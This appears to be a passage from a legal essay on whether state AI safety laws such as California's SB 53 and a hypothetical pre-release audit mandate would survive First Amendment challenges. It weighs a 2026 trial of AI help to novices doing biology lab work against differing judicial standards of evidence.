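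Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words are speech. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was protected. Judge Davila's 2026 ruling that California's personalised feeds were not protected gives states a related argument. But chatbots compose sentences, which look more like speech than a feed's selection of posts does, even if no person chose the words.

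Evidence about harm from chatbots could be better than the evidence about social media. A chatbot company may have a record of everything its product told a child, so an investigator can see whether it encouraged or discouraged suicide, which a log of hours spent on Instagram can't show. But even a shocking transcript doesn't establish how often such conversations happen or whether the child would have been safe without the chatbot. Researchers could estimate the effect of break reminders by randomly assigning some adult users to a version that has them and comparing their moods and hours of use with other users'.

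### Duties to test and report

Unlike a parental-consent law, which keeps some teenagers off a website, SB 53 does not keep anyone from using a model, so a developer challenging it would have to argue mainly that the law compels the developer to speak. The incident-reporting requirement is the least vulnerable to that argument because the reports go to the government and describe events, much like the accident reports that airlines and drug makers file.

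An earlier NetChoice victory makes the published risk framework more vulnerable to a legal challenge. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the block on California's requirement that businesses assess risks to children. It reasoned that the requirement made companies give opinions about which content might harm children and pushed them to restrict that content. Weeks later, the same court ruled against a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation.

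SB 53 also requires companies to make judgments about risk, but the 2024 opinion left room for laws that make businesses measure and disclose other kinds of risk from their services. Engineers can test a product's abilities, such as whether a model can help someone make a weapon, while deciding whether a post is hateful means judging other people's opinions. California has a good argument that this difference matters, though a developer could reply that estimating the chance of a catastrophe also involves a great deal of opinion.

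These reporting duties can also produce evidence. Like social media platforms, AI companies have the best information about their own products, including unreleased models, failed tests and attempts at misuse. A reporting law gives the state some of that information before the state tries to justify a stricter one.

### A harm that is still a forecast

Researchers can measure depression in teenagers even though they disagree about its cause, but an AI-assisted pandemic has not happened, so there are no deaths from one to count.

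Suppose the chance of a biological attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and an attack would kill 100,000 people. If AI doubled the chance to 2 in 1,000, the expected number of deaths would rise from 100 to 200 a year. But most centuries would pass without an attack either way, so nobody could detect the change by counting attacks. If courts required direct proof of harm, a state could act only after a catastrophe, and perhaps not even then.

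Free-speech law has no settled way to weigh a small chance of an enormous harm. In 1951, when the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders, four justices endorsed discounting the gravity of an evil by its improbability. The Court later abandoned that approach for advocacy of lawbreaking, and since 1969 it has let the government punish such speech only if it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. The Court was more willing to accept a forecast of harm in the TikTok case, but that case concerned an act of Congress and national security.

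States have one advantage that they lacked against Meta and Google. AI companies have themselves identified biological misuse as a serious emerging risk, and a state could quote those warnings if one of the companies sued, although a warning that misuse might happen is weaker than evidence that it will.

### What a trial with 153 novices found

Some parts of the forecast can be tested. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work relevant to making a virus. The participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with no instruction except training in safety and in using AI.

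The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and another 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests. The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks, which involved growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent).

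A company challenging an AI law would quote those figures. The state would reply that participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced the chance of success, made no difference or more than doubled it.

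The trial was also too small to settle the question, because few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36 percent of the time. The result is decent evidence that those models didn't give beginners a huge benefit, but weak evidence that they gave none.

The trial is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials, which more capable models may do less often. Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows people how to handle cells. The researchers warned against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial did not test what trained biologists could do with AI, or whether beginners could set up a laboratory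 and obtain the materials.

New trials would help, but their results would also go out of date quickly. This trial ended in August 2025, and companies had released newer models by the time the results appeared the following February. Evidence in the social media cases also ages, though more slowly, as with the study of Facebook's early years. In an AI case, the evidence could be out of date before the judge held a hearing.

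### A law that requires an audit before release

Suppose a state bars companies from releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until an outside auditor certifies that the model would not substantially help someone make a biological weapon. A trade association brings a facial challenge before the law takes effect.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act goes this far, but the idea is not far-fetched. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). An ethics watchdog alleges that the federal government already runs a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, and has sued for information about it (Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

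A court would first have to decide whether releasing a model is speech. The association could argue, as xAI did in Colorado, that developers express themselves by deciding how a model behaves. It could also cite *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software because programmers use code to exchange ideas. But the court added that what code does also matters when a judge considers the government's reasons for regulating it.

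A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are harder to describe as an exchange of ideas than source code is, because people can't read them. The state could compare its audit to a drug safety test, but the comparison is imperfect because an auditor would have to ask the model questions and judge its answers. If a model failed because it explained how to grow a pathogen, the law would start to look content-based. An audit of whether thieves could steal the weights would avoid that problem.

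If release isn't speech and the law doesn't burden speech in some other way, the state needs only a rational basis and would almost certainly win, whatever the trial of 153 novices found. If release is speech, the law also resembles a licensing system for publications, which courts view with great suspicion. In 1965 the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and gave film distributors a right to prompt review in court. An audit law with no deadline would be hard to defend even if the danger were well established.

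The judges in the Ohio case disagreed, and although none of them was writing about AI, their approaches would require different things of an AI safety statute if release counted as speech.

| Approach | Evidence the state would need | What the challenger would need |
|---|---|---|
| Clay | Credible expert findings that models could contribute to an attack, and a reason why milder measures would fail | Proof that the danger is implausible or that the audit is unnecessary |
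| Batchelder | Possibly none at first | A list of covered models, how companies release each one, and what expression is involved |
| Ritz | Proof that the audit is necessary and that narrower measures would not work | A workable alternative, or examples of harmless models that the law covers |
| *Turner* | Substantial evidence from which legislators could reasonably predict an attack and expect audits to reduce the risk | Proof that the prediction was unreasonable or that the law burdens far more speech than necessary |

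Judge Clay accepted a "potentially significant connection" between social media and harm, so he might accept official warnings and laboratory studies about AI even if they didn't prove that it would cause a biological attack. But the rule he relied on requires more evidence when a harm is novel, and an attack that succeeded because of a chatbot would be novel, even though biological attacks are not.

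He also thought parental consent was a marginal burden, which would be hard to say of a ban on releasing a product. But the state might be better able than Ohio was to explain why a milder law wouldn't work, because a company can't get a model's weights back once people have downloaded them. That argument is much weaker for a model that runs only on the company's own computers, because the company can switch it off.

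The association might also find it easier to assert users' rights. In the lead opinion for the Sixth Circuit, Clay called the conflict between platforms and children unique, and he did not expect the same result where the interests of speakers and platforms were better aligned. Adult researchers who want to use a new model may have much the same interest as the company that wants to release it.

Judge Batchelder would first ask what the law covers. Suppose it applies to 12 models. Companies offer nine of them only through their own apps and let anyone download the other three. Publishing the three might be speech even if running the nine is a service. She cited a 2026 Sixth Circuit decision about a law requiring registered sex offenders to show their legal names on social media. That decision held that the answer can depend on the speaker, the platform and the speech involved.

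This burden would be easier to meet than it was in Ohio. Few companies can afford to train such models, so an association could probably describe nearly all of them, whereas NetChoice had thousands of websites to describe. If the association didn't do this, the state could win without filing any evidence about biology. A single developer could still challenge the law as applied to its own model.

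Judge Ritz accepted that social media harms minors and still voted against Ohio, so stronger evidence of danger would not necessarily persuade him. Auditing an AI model only before release has a weakness similar to the one he saw in one-time parental consent, because a company may later connect the model to new tools, and users who download it may retrain it to remove its safeguards. A state would need evidence that the audit predicts how dangerous the model will be after release, or it would have to require further audits.

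He would probably also ask why the law covered a model built only to write software, and why the state couldn't instead rely on safety classifiers or require laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA. The trial of novices doesn't show how well classifiers work, because the researchers switched them off for everyone who used AI. A trial that compared the same model with and without classifiers would be more useful.

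If a court treated the law as content-neutral, it would apply *Turner* deference, and the state's chances would be much better. Legislators could rely on expert testimony, companies' own test results and reasonable predictions, without having to prove that an attack was coming. One inconclusive trial would not defeat the law. However, a state has a weaker claim to deference than Congress.

The state would also have to avoid a gap in its evidence like the one Justice Kennedy found between dropped stations and financial harm. Many claims about AI and biology rest on benchmarks, written tests on which models now match or outperform experts. Hong and colleagues found that models with excellent scores gave beginners little measurable help in completing the laboratory work. If the state filed only benchmark scores, it would show that a model can answer expert-level biology questions, but not that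 releasing it makes an attack more likely.
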